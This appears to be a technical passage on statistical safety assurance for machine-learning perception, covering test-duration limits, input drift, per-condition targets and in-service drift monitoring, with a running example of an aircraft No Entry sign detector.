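Littlewood and Strigini, and Butler and Finelli, argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical systems. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years, and the software could not change in that time.

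Berk and colleagues examine whether redundancy can make such tests feasible. For a single car sensor with a limit of 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour, they calculate, using a Bayesian method, that a test would need 19.2 million hours without an error. They also consider a system of three identical sensors with a majority vote, which fails only when at least two sensors are wrong in the same measurement cycle.

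| Correlation between the sensors' errors | Error-free test hours for each sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5,900 |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 19.2 million |

With errors this rare, the correlation nearly equals the probability that one sensor is wrong when another is. The 5,900 hours are therefore enough only if no more than about one in 10,000 of a sensor's errors coincides with another sensor's error. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrating this would probably take more testing, but they don't specify how much.

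For a majority vote among three sensors, showing directly that errors rarely coincide could take as much testing as redundancy was supposed to save. Two coincident errors are a system failure, so testers would still have to test the whole system against the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Redundancy reduces the testing only if other evidence supports independence, such as sensors that work on different physical principles. The freight train has the same difficulty, because its six channels together are allowed to miss at most one obstacle in 800,000. A direct test would need 2.4 million independent obstacles without a failure, and one train meeting two obstacles a day would take about 3,300 years to encounter that many.

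Targets per encounter can also shorten a test, but only if testers can stage encounters faster than they occur in service. In normal service, an aircraft approaches a No Entry sign once every two flight hours, so 15,000 approaches take 30,000 flight hours, as long as testing the equivalent limit of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. A car with a camera at the height of the aircraft's might drive past 20 signs an hour and complete 15,000 approaches in 750 hours, provided the signs and conditions varied enough. If a missing alert were a major failure, the same car would need 75,000 hours, and if it were catastrophic, 750 million.

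## When the miss probability drifts

The calculations and tests so far treat p as a constant, but drift in the inputs can change it. If the No Entry detector's p rises from 0.10 to 0.15 in service, the alert fails 13 times as often, and the results of the original test no longer apply.

### How long p stays constant

Pai lists a constant probability among the conditions for using the binomial formula. Pai argues that the sign detector meets this condition because the images in a sequence all come from the same distribution, and a fixed network has a fixed miss probability when its input distribution is fixed. Pai adds that the inputs may drift over the long run, so engineers should state the safety objective for an exposure period in which they expect the input distribution to be stable.

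This condition has to hold from the collection of the test images to the last flight that relies on the test, because the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is an average over many operations and developers measure p months or years before most of them take place. Read literally, the condition covers only one taxi operation, which makes it easy to satisfy because the operation lasts only minutes.

Reliability engineers have long stated the period over which their claims hold. *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2020) quotes the British Standards definition of reliability, which refers to performing a function "under stated conditions for a stated period of time". Pai does not suggest how long the period should be or how to find it. Developers could measure p repeatedly and see when it starts to change. To measure it to within 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) with 95% confidence, they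 need about 2,400 approaches if the network tends to miss either all the frames of an approach or none. A test car that passes 20 signs an hour would take 120 hours, so measuring p once a week would require driving it 17 hours a day.

Even a long stable record would not guarantee that p will stay constant. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) reports the weekly performance, through 2022 and 2023, of a classifier that recognises internet-connected devices by their network traffic. Performance declined overall, but unevenly, and for some devices it recovered. Network traffic changes for different reasons than airport scenes do, but in both cases good performance in one quarter is weak evidence of good performance in the next.

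### Causes of drift, from minutes to years

Light and weather change within hours. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, studied YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, without retraining it. They set its confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, with the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36%.

Designers can't assume that the conditions that are hard for one detector will be hard for another. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared clear, foggy, rainy and night scenes and found night the hardest. Darkness should have less effect on the traffic-sign detector in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), because it combines a camera with lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, and the coating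 on traffic signs reflects that light strongly back to the sensor.

Sensors can deteriorate in minutes or over years. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026), a test counted as successful if a network detected a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. The success rate was 100% in dry weather and 8.3% with rain on the lens. Clearing the lens with air jets raised it to 41.6%. Each condition was recorded for only 100 seconds, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to be chance. More slowly, a camera mounting can wear and let the camera vibrate. Lazar and colleagues also found that a shift of less than one degree between lidar and camera was enough that the two sensors' views of a sign no longer lined up. Precision fell so much that they abandoned their first design.

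New objects and places can appear at any time. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which many older datasets lack, so a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. The paper distinguishes such changes from a *domain mismatch*, a difference between the development data and the data in service that can exist from the first day, for example because the production car has a different camera. A mismatch makes the tested value of p wrong from the start.

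The way people use a system can change as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, and a hospital robot whose surroundings look different when it delivers medicine than when it cleans. An airline could similarly change the sign detector's operating conditions by moving aircraft from daytime passenger flights to night cargo. If it moved them from the invented airport A to airport B, p would triple in a day.

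### When only the number of signs changes

Hodge and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift, where x is an input and y its correct label.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the sign detector | Effect on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(x) | More approaches at night | Rises or falls |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs, P(y) | More signs per flight, with the same appearance | None |
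| Concept shift | The correct label for a given input, P(y given x) | A new rule makes another kind of sign count as No Entry | Rises if the network ignores the new kind |

A pure label shift leaves p and q unchanged because both refer only to occasions when a sign is present. It changes the number of approaches per flight hour, and therefore the number of missing alerts. Engineers account for this by converting the exposure.

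Targets for false detections are more sensitive. Suppose a network finds 90% of signs and reports a sign in one of every 1,000 frames that have none. In 10,000 frames, of which 1,000 contain a sign, it makes 900 correct reports and 9 false ones, so 1% of its reports are wrong. If only 100 frames contain a sign, it makes 90 correct reports and about 10 false ones, so 10% are wrong. That would exceed a 5% limit on wrong reports, even though the network's error rates per frame with and without a sign haven't changed.

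*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) does not count a change in class frequencies as drift, on the grounds that it normally has no effect on accuracy. That is true if errors are equally common in all classes, which *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* explicitly assumes. But the sign detector may miss 10% of signs and has to keep false alarms below 2% of the frames without a sign, so its overall accuracy would fall as signs became more common, even though p stayed the same.

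### Two kinds of approach with the same average

Suppose that p is 0.08 on 95% of approaches and 0.48 on the other 5%, when the sun is low behind the sign. The average is

0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.48 = 0.10

so the network meets Pai's requirement. With the rule that seven misses in 12 frames cause a failure, the encounter failure probability is

- 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on the ordinary approaches
- 0.33 on the approaches with low sun
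- 0.95 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 0.33 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻² overall

The alert fails on one approach in 60, which is 84 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and more than 300 times the result for a constant p of 0.10. Almost all the failures happen in low sun. With these miss probabilities, the alert would meet the limit only if low sun occurred on no more than about one approach in 1,800.

The binomial formula fails in this example even without drift, because low sun lasts for the whole approach, which gives the frames a correlation of 0.084. Low sun could affect exactly 5% of approaches every year, in which case the input distribution is stable and Pai's condition holds.

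Real test results can hide a difficult condition in the same way. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a camera detector on 24,650 labelled people in BDD100K, a collection of American driving images, and sorted the results by weather and time of day.

| Condition | People found | People missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 35% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 35% |
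| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 42% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 77% |

The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1% of the total, so they barely affect the overall share missed. They are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if all 22 were independent, the true share missed in fog could be from about 55% to 92%, and people in the same image are probably not independent.

### A slow rise

Now suppose that p rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.20 over five years, perhaps because the camera ages and airports change their signs. The average p is 0.15, and inserting it into the binomial formula gives q = 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. The correct average is the mean of q over the whole range:

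(1/0.10) × ∫ q(p) dp, from p = 0.10 to p = 0.20, ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

This is 5.5 times the limit, and about 60% more than the average p suggests.

| Year | p | Average q | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Half |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 times |
| 4 | 0.16 to 0.18 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 7 times |
| 5 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 15 times |

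More than half of the missing alerts occur in the fifth year. The current value of q passes the limit after about 14 months, but the average since the start passes it after about 25 months.

Averaging p understates the risk because q rises more and more steeply as p increases. If p is 0.05 on half of the approaches and 0.15 on the other half, its average is still 0.10. Compared with a constant p of 0.10, the better half lowers q by about 5 × 10⁻⁵, while the worse half raises it by 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. The average q is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, nearly seven times the value for a constant p. Such a curve is *convex*, and *Jensen's inequality* states that the average value of a convex function is at least as large as its value at the average input. With seven misses in 12 frames, the curve is convex up to p = 6/11, or about 0.55.

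With a confirmation rule, engineers have to calculate q for each condition or period and then average the results. Averaging p first would be harmless if every missed frame counted as a failure, because the expected number of missed frames is proportional to p.

### One threshold under new conditions

Patel and Jung used four separately trained PointPillars networks to test their threshold for discarding uncertain boxes under new conditions. The combined detector reports a car when at least three of the four networks find one. Patel and Jung measured the uncertainty of each report in two ways, by how much the networks' boxes differ and by the networks' confidence that a car exists.

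The target limits the share of wrong boxes among those the system keeps, averaged over frames. Before computing any results, Patel and Jung fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus two looser ones of 5% and 10% for exploration. They selected each threshold with *Learn then Test*, a procedure that keeps the probability of exceeding the limit below 5% if later data resemble the data used for the selection. They then applied each threshold unchanged to different data and used a second test to classify the limit as met, exceeded or inconclusive.

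The study covered three changes, each in both directions: between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. Each dataset had its own detector, so changing the dataset also changed the set of networks.

At limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, there was too little data to select any threshold. The other three limits, with two measures of uncertainty and five random splits of the data, produced 240 outcomes. When each frame was counted as independent evidence, 168 of these outcomes were conclusive.

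| Change | Limit of 1% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far | Exceeded in one of five divisions of KITTI, for one measure | Exceeded in at least four of five, for at least one measure |
| Far to near | Exceeded in three of five divisions of nuScenes, for one measure | Met in all five |
| Clear to rain | Never shown to be exceeded | Exceeded in at least four of five, for at least one measure |
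| Rain to clear | Never shown to be exceeded | Met in all five |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Exceeded in all five, for one measure | Exceeded in all five, for one measure |

Developers often summarise an uncertainty measure by how well it separates correct boxes from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one of the measures, this score was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so a developer relying on it could easily have missed the effect of rain. Wrong boxes were more common in rain and were spread differently over the frames, and the average share of them that passed the threshold rose from 9% to 17%.

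When Patel and Jung counted each recording once, however, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. All five came from nuScenes and showed that the loosest limit, 10%, was met. At a limit of 1%, the zero-failure bound requires 368 independent recordings for the second test alone, but the nuScenes validation set has 150, of which 24 were made in daytime rain. The frame-by-frame results therefore give good reason to expect problems after conditions change, but they do not prove that the limits were exceeded.

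The study limits false detections but not misses. After a change of condition, the thresholds that still met the 1% limit did so by discarding most of the cars the networks had found, keeping at most 29% of the correct boxes. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner, tested separately under each condition.

### A separate limit for each condition

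The overall rate of false detections is a weighted average of the rates under each condition, so it can't exceed the worst of them. Patel and Jung use this to show that a limit met under every condition is met for any mix of conditions. The same is true of q. If q is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ both in ordinary light and in low sun, an airline can fly at any time of day without exceeding the limit, as long as each condition still looks as it did in the test data. In the example with two kinds of approach, the network's p in low sun would have to fall from 0.48 to 0.124.

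Such a *worst-condition target* requires much more data. Testers need about 15,000 approaches without a missing alert for each condition. If low sun affects 5% of approaches, collecting 15,000 low-sun approaches in ordinary driving takes 300,000 approaches in total. Testers can reduce that total by driving when the sun is low, which distorts the overall average but not the result for low sun. A claim about several conditions at once also needs a stricter error probability for each.

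A lower confidence threshold can reduce misses under a hard condition, but it causes more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues measured this tradeoff for a limit of 20% missed objects. On a set of images taken in fog, rain, sand and snow, a single threshold missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, in their other dataset, meeting the same limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make a car's emergency brakes unusable without heavy filtering. The detector did not find 11% to 18% of objects at any threshold they considered, so it could not have met a limit of 10%.

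Separate thresholds also require the system to recognise the current condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image, but their estimators could not distinguish fog from other conditions. A single threshold that passes the test under every condition avoids this problem. Patel and Jung tried one for both near and far cars. No test showed it exceeding a limit, but at close range it discarded more correct boxes than a threshold chosen for that range alone.

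If the network cannot meet the limit in low sun, the manufacturer can exclude low sun from the operating domain and switch the alert off. The pilot would then lose the backup when the sign is hardest to see.

### Weighting conditions by expected use

A limit on the weighted average is less demanding, because it lets the detector perform worse under rare conditions. If w is the share of approaches under each condition, the requirement is

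Σ w · q ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴

summed over all conditions. CUBICS works in a similar way. Herd and colleagues divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and assume that the failure probability is roughly constant only within each one. They estimate it separately for each situation and weight the estimates by how often they expect the situation to occur.

For the sign detector, suppose that ordinary light and low sun each receive half of the limit.

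| | Worst-condition target | Weighted target, budget split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Highest q, ordinary light (95%) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Highest q, low sun (5%) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Highest p, ordinary light | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| Highest p, low sun | 0.124 | 0.179 |
| Approaches to test, ordinary light | 15,000 | 28,500 |
| Approaches to test, low sun | 15,000 | 1,500 |

The limits on p assume that frames are independent within each condition. The weighted target requires the same total amount of testing, but only a tenth as many low-sun approaches, which are the hardest to collect.

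But the weighted target depends on low sun affecting 5% of approaches. If the airline changes its timetable and the share rises to 20%, a detector exactly at both limits has a q of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the allowed value. The weights can drift even if the network performs as well as before in each condition.

Dividing conditions more finely makes the estimates more specific but leaves less data for each. Three conditions with two values each, such as rainy or dry, windy or calm, and day or night, produce eight situations. In the test by Herd and colleagues, only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Their method starts from a neutral assumption of 50% and adjusts it based on the evidence, so this single miss produced an estimated detection rate of 33%, with high stated uncertainty. That estimate is more sensible than 0%, but it mostly reflects the starting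 assumption.

Mislabeled conditions can also distort the estimates. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some results from clear days to fog at dawn. The fog category had so few results of its own that even a small number of wrong labels made the detector look noticeably better in fog. When the system is unsure which situation it is in, CUBICS splits each result between the possible situations. A miss with an 80% probability of belonging to one situation and 20% to another counts as 0.8 of a miss in the first and 0.2 in the second.

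### Leaving room for a decline

Engineers can also set a stricter limit at the start, so that p can rise for a while without exceeding the actual limit. If p rises by 0.02 a year, as in the earlier example, the starting limit has to be 0.02 lower than the actual limit for each year until the next full test.

| Time until the next full test | Highest starting p if q must always stay within the limit | Highest starting p if only the average q must |
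|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.104 | 0.113 |
| 2 years | 0.084 | 0.101 |
| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.057 |

The second column of limits is more lenient because it lets good early years offset bad later ones, but passengers in the fifth year still face the higher risk. For a two-year interval, the stricter rule requires a miss rate about a third lower than a constant p would. A five-year interval would require a network that misses only one frame in 40, so it may be cheaper to test more often.

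The margin is only as accurate as the estimate of the yearly rise, and nobody has the data to make that estimate for a new system. An engineer could instead define the margin by how much the images change. Sikar and Garcez (2022), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, brightened images of a simulated road by adding the same amount to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and compared a network's steering with the correct steering. The network still followed the road at +40, was at its limit at +80 and no longer steered at +120. An engineer could use such a test to set a maximum change in brightness. But this was a toy simulation with one kind of change, and a new type of sign could cause a network to fail without making the image any brighter.

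The table also assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. A correlation of 0.1 lowers the limit on p from 0.124 to 0.009. Even a detector that started with no misses would exceed that limit within six months if p rose by 0.02 a year.

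## Monitoring in service and acting on drift

If the No Entry detector's p doubles in service, the alert fails once in about 260 approaches instead of once in 20,000. The crew would probably not notice, because the pilot normally sees the sign anyway and has little reason to report that no alert sounded. Engineers therefore need another way to detect drift. They also have to decide in advance how soon they must detect it and how they will respond.

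### Working without labels

Calculating p requires knowing which frames contain a sign. People label the frames during testing, but not in service. When the network detects no sign, its output is the same whether the taxiway has none or the network missed one. Engineers can use several substitutes for labels, but each misses some kinds of failure.

| Substitute | What engineers compare | What they can overlook |
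|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Brightness, contrast and other features of recent and older images | Whether the change affects misses |
| Neuron activations | How strongly neurons inside the network respond in testing and in service | Missed objects that produce ordinary responses |
| Disagreement between sensors | Objects that one sensor reports and another does not | Objects that every sensor misses |
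| Later labelling | Recorded frames that people label on the ground | Drift since the latest labelled recording |

Disagreement between the freight train's camera channels can reveal that one has deteriorated, but it can miss failures they share. If two channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, they disagree on 7.7% of obstacles. If one deteriorates and misses 8%, they disagree on 11.4%. If instead 4% of obstacles are now of a new kind that neither channel can detect, each channel's miss rate almost doubles, but the disagreement falls slightly, to 7.4%.

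The No Entry detector has only one camera, but later frames can reveal earlier misses. Once the network has detected a sign at close range, software can count the misses in the frames recorded between 85 and 66 metres. This does not work for signs that the network never detects. Engineers could find those by comparing the aircraft's recorded position with a map of the airport's signs. The recorder must also save approaches on which the network reported nothing, or the labelled sample will lack the worst failures.

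### Fourteen days a year

Suppose that p is normally 0.1 and sometimes doubles to 0.2, so that q rises from 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.9 × 10⁻³. If x is the share of approaches in the drifted state, the yearly average meets the limit when

(1 − x) · 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ + x · 3.9 × 10⁻³ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴

which gives x ≤ 3.9%, or about 14 days a year. An aircraft in the invented fleet makes 1,500 approaches a year, so it may make about 58 of them in the drifted state. Engineers have to detect the drift and respond to it within that number.

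People can quickly detect a doubling of the per-frame miss probability, p, from 0.1 to 0.2 if they label every frame. A *sequential test* keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each frame, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result at p = 0.2 divided by its probability at p = 0.1, so a miss doubles the score and a hit multiplies it by 8/9. If the alarm sounds at a score of 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. If frames are independent and the test starts when the drift does, the score reaches 100 after about nine approaches on average.

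| p after the drift | q after the drift | Time allowed per year | Approaches by one aircraft in that time | Labelled approaches needed to detect the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 88 days | 360 | 31 |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 14 days | 58 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 3.9 × 10⁻² | 1.4 days | 6 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 3.4 hours | 0.6 | 1 |

If p rises to 0.5, a single approach already uses more than the year's allowance, so no monitor that learns from completed approaches can react in time. Correlated frames also slow detection. If the network misses either all the frames of an approach or none, telling 0.2 from 0.1 takes about 100 approaches. (Such a detector would have exceeded its limit before the drift began.)

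Waiting for a missing alert is much slower, taking about 260 approaches on average, more than four times the 58 allowed. A fleet of 500 aircraft makes that many approaches in about three hours, so pooling data helps when a problem affects all the aircraft, such as a new sign design, but not when one aircraft's camera has come loose.

### An alarm 68 minutes before failure

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for detecting changes in the input without labels. The method trains a small neural network to decide which of two images is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, so it is right half the time.

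The method treats each taxi run as one *episode* and takes only one random image from it, because images from the same run resemble each other. It pairs this image with an older one that it has kept out of training. A score starts at 1 and rises by a factor of 1.46 after each correct answer and falls by a factor of 0.54 after each wrong one. After n episodes with S correct answers, the score is

M = eˢ / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

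The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100. If the network is only guessing, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. After each episode, the network trains further on the new image, so it can learn to recognise changes absent from its original data.

The main test used a flight simulator. Luo and colleagues trained the network on 639 taxi runs between 8 am and 5 pm, then gave it evening runs in chronological order. They repeated this 100 times and compared the method with two versions of an older method.

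| Method | Average number of evening runs before the alarm | Average time of the alarm | Trials without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 5:12 pm | 0 of 100 |
| Older method, using features from a trained network | 37.4 | 5:30 pm | 1 of 100 |
| Older method, using the images directly | 161.2 | 7:25 pm | 34 of 100 |

In separate simulations, an aircraft steered by a network trained only on morning images consistently failed to taxi along the runway after about 6:20 pm. The new method therefore gave 68 minutes' warning on average. It took 14.5 runs on average, close to the minimum of 13 that an unbroken series of correct answers needs to reach 100.

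In 300 trials without any change, the method raised two false alarms (0.67%). It detected a slightly misaligned camera in all 100 trials, after 21.8 runs on average, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials with a correctly aligned camera. In a hardware test, a robot floating on a granite table repeatedly approached a docking target, and the researchers covered a little more of the target after each run. The alarm sounded at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

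The 68-minute figure depends on how often the simulated aircraft taxied, which was 361 runs in five hours, or about 72 an hour. An aircraft that makes four approaches a day would need three and a half days to complete 14.5 runs, still within the 14 days. Less visible changes take longer to detect. In tests on a standard set of small photographs, five of 15 kinds of image damage took more than 58 images to detect on average, and compression took 313.

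When a monitor runs for months and nothing changes, its score tends to shrink, because a wrong answer lowers the score more than a correct one raises it. After 100 unchanged episodes, the score is typically about six millionths, and the network then needs 44 correct answers in a row, instead of 13, to raise the alarm. Engineers can restart the score regularly, but each restart adds a new 1% risk of a false alarm. With a restart every 29 approaches, the fleet of 500 aircraft could have about 260 false alarms a year.

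The 1% guarantee also requires every ordering of the episodes to be equally likely. Real operating conditions vary with the time of day and the season, so a network could recognise November images as more recent than July images even if every year is alike. The sign detector's engineers would have to compare November images with those from earlier Novembers to avoid an alarm every autumn.

### Reusing the original test images

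An alarm does not show how much p has changed. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes estimating this from the labelled test images that developers already have. During operation, the system records a histogram of each selected neuron's response strengths. It does not need to store the camera images, which also protects privacy. Engineers then remove the fewest test images needed to make the histograms for the remaining images match those from operation, and recalculate the miss rate on the images that remain.

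Suppose the sign detector's test set contains 10,000 images in the proportions of the invented airport A, and the aircraft now operates at airport B. If the neurons' responses distinguish the four kinds of view, engineers can match airport B by keeping these images:

| View of the sign | Images in the test set | Images kept | Misses among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 8,000 | 1,760 | 0 |
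| Rain | 1,000 | 480 | 0 |
| Low sun behind the sign | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Sign partly hidden | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,200 | 960 |

The miss rate among the remaining images is 30%, which is the correct value for airport B. The estimate is less precise because it uses only 3,200 images. At 99.9% confidence, the tolerance from Hoeffding's inequality grows from about 0.019 to 0.034.

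Finding the smallest set of images to remove is a *mixed integer linear programming* problem, in which a solver decides whether to remove each image, subject to linear constraints. The constraints keep the difference between the two histograms below a chosen tolerance in every bin. This limits how much the inputs differ, but it doesn't limit the error in the estimated miss rate. Two sets of images can have matching histograms for every neuron and still contain different combinations of responses across neurons.

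Cheng and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed how common the digits were, used 20 neurons and set the tolerance to 0.01. A laptop usually found the solution in under 15 minutes. In most experiments, the mix of digits in the remaining test images moved closer to the mix in operation. They did not check whether the recalculated error rate was correct.

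A tolerance of 0.01 would be too coarse for the sign detector if low sun raised p to 0.48. In the example with two kinds of approach, which used that value, the alert met its limit only if low sun affected at most one approach in 1,800, and 0.01 is 18 times that share. The method also cannot estimate the miss rate for conditions absent from the test set, such as snow, because removing images cannot add a missing condition.

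### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

Many monitors look for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ from the training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that such inputs can be safe and familiar ones can be dangerous. For example, fresh snow beside the taxiway may change most of an image without affecting the sign, while slight fading may change only the sign and cause a miss. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches.

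Luo and colleagues argue for monitoring inputs anyway, because performance can remain good while a problem slowly builds, then suddenly collapse. Errors can also stay hidden while other parts of the system compensate for them. In both cases, a monitor that measures only performance would warn too late. This is a good reason to investigate when an input alarm goes off, but it does not justify treating every alarm as a rise in p.

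Counting a monitor as protection is more demanding. In the example with two kinds of approach, 5% of approaches have low sun, and the alert fails on a third of those. Suppose a monitor switches the alert off and informs the crew whenever it recognises low sun. The monitor would have to recognise almost 99% of low-sun approaches for the remaining approaches to meet the limit. Developers can collect examples of low sun to test this, but they have no representative examples of conditions that nobody anticipated.

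### Reserving part of the target for the unexpected

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, divide a failure target between operation inside the intended scope and operation outside it. Their example is a car in Germany that has to recognise stop signs. The probability that the network misses a sign without warning the rest of the system must be at most 0.002. They treat each encounter with a sign as a single image.

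The car might cross into France, or the design of the signs might change. Nobody can test every situation outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there:

failure probability ≤ p(in) · (1 − p(out)) + p(out)

p(in) is the failure probability inside the scope, and p(out) is the share of operation outside it. If p(out) is 0.0005, p(in) can be at most (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015. Further evidence is then added step by step, using invented values.

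| Evidence included so far | Highest failure probability in testing |
|---|---|
| Tests inside the scope only | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of operation is outside the scope | 0.0015 |
| A run-time check catches at least 30% of failures inside the scope | 0.0021 |
| GPS detects 99% of trips abroad, which make up half of the operation outside the scope | 0.0025 |
| Up to 0.1% of test images have wrong labels | 0.0015 |

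The last row shows the effect of labelling errors at this level. In a test of 100,000 images at 99.99% confidence, the target of 0.002 allows just under 149 misses if every label is correct and just under 64 if 0.1% of labels are wrong (without the other adjustments).

Kläs and colleagues estimate p(out) from fleet data and expert judgement, and treat it as growing with time. If it grew by 0.0005 a year, it would use up the whole target after four years, even if the network never failed inside its scope. The assurance case therefore needs an expiry date or regular updates.

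They count GPS as protection because developers can estimate how often it detects a border crossing. They advise against giving a number to general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, since developers can measure how often such detectors raise false alarms but not what share of all unfamiliar inputs the detectors catch. They still recommend these detectors as a last line of defence.

Under a strict limit, assuming that the detector always fails outside its scope greatly reduces the time it can operate there. If the sign detector's q is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ inside its scope and 1 outside it, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ allows about 1.3 hours a year outside the scope instead of 14 days. Those 1.3 hours amount to one approach every four or five years for each aircraft. An engineer would need either a reliable way to detect operation outside the scope or evidence that the detector does not always fail there.

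### In-service duties

EASA's 2024 concept paper places the main duties on the company applying for approval. It has to identify the data that the aircraft must record to detect declining performance and check assumptions about the operating domain, and it has to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. EASA gives no values for these, but the 14-day calculation is one way to derive an evaluation period. For aircraft, EASA suggests adapting the process for mandatory maintenance checks, which would treat drift much like a hidden failure with an inspection interval.

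The concept paper also expects the system to detect inputs from outside its operating domain and remain safe through alerts and procedures when they occur. It acknowledges that this is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. If in-service data reveals an unsafe condition, EASA can issue an airworthiness directive, which airlines are directly responsible for following. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests first asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, and only then discussing detailed routes to approval.

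ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, includes measures to take during operation. UL 4600 calls on manufacturers to provide safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds for checking whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Neither document prescribes a maximum miss rate or a reaction time, and both are written more for manufacturers than for drivers or fleet operators. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

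### After the alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend preparing, before deployment, an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately to an alarm, assess its significance and correct the problem. The sign detector may have only 58 approaches before it exceeds its yearly limit, so an airline must be able to carry out the immediate response within days.

One option is to restrict the operating domain. If the airline lowers the maximum taxiing speed from 30 to 25 knots, the detection window grows from 12 frames to 25. The alert then fails only if the network misses too many frames in both halves of the approach. If frames are independent and p = 0.2, the probability of this is at most (3.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the limit. The extra frames help much less if low sun or a dirty lens causes the drift.

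Another option is to hand the task to a person or a simpler system. For the sign detector, this means switching off the alert and telling the crew. An automated car can slow down, switch to a less capable but well-proven backup, or ask the driver to take over. Some systems can instead allow for perception errors while driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) estimate a range of situations that could have produced the network's output and let the car act on the most dangerous of them. In simulation, this prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 otherwise unsafe scenarios, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average.

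Engineers can also change the derived target while keeping the safety objective. For example, if the confirmation rule requires four detections instead of six, p can be as high as 0.230. A network with p = 0.2 then complies again, but it must produce far fewer false detections. Relaxing the safety objective would be harder to justify, because the objective depends on the consequences of a missing alert, which drift does not change.

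Retraining can remove the cause, but it takes longer and weakens the earlier evidence. A retrained network is a different function and may miss signs that the old one detected. EASA's proposed rules would also prevent safety-related systems from learning continuously in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, so each new version would need its own assessment before release. (The same restriction might affect a monitor that trains after every episode, unless it runs outside the safety-related system.)

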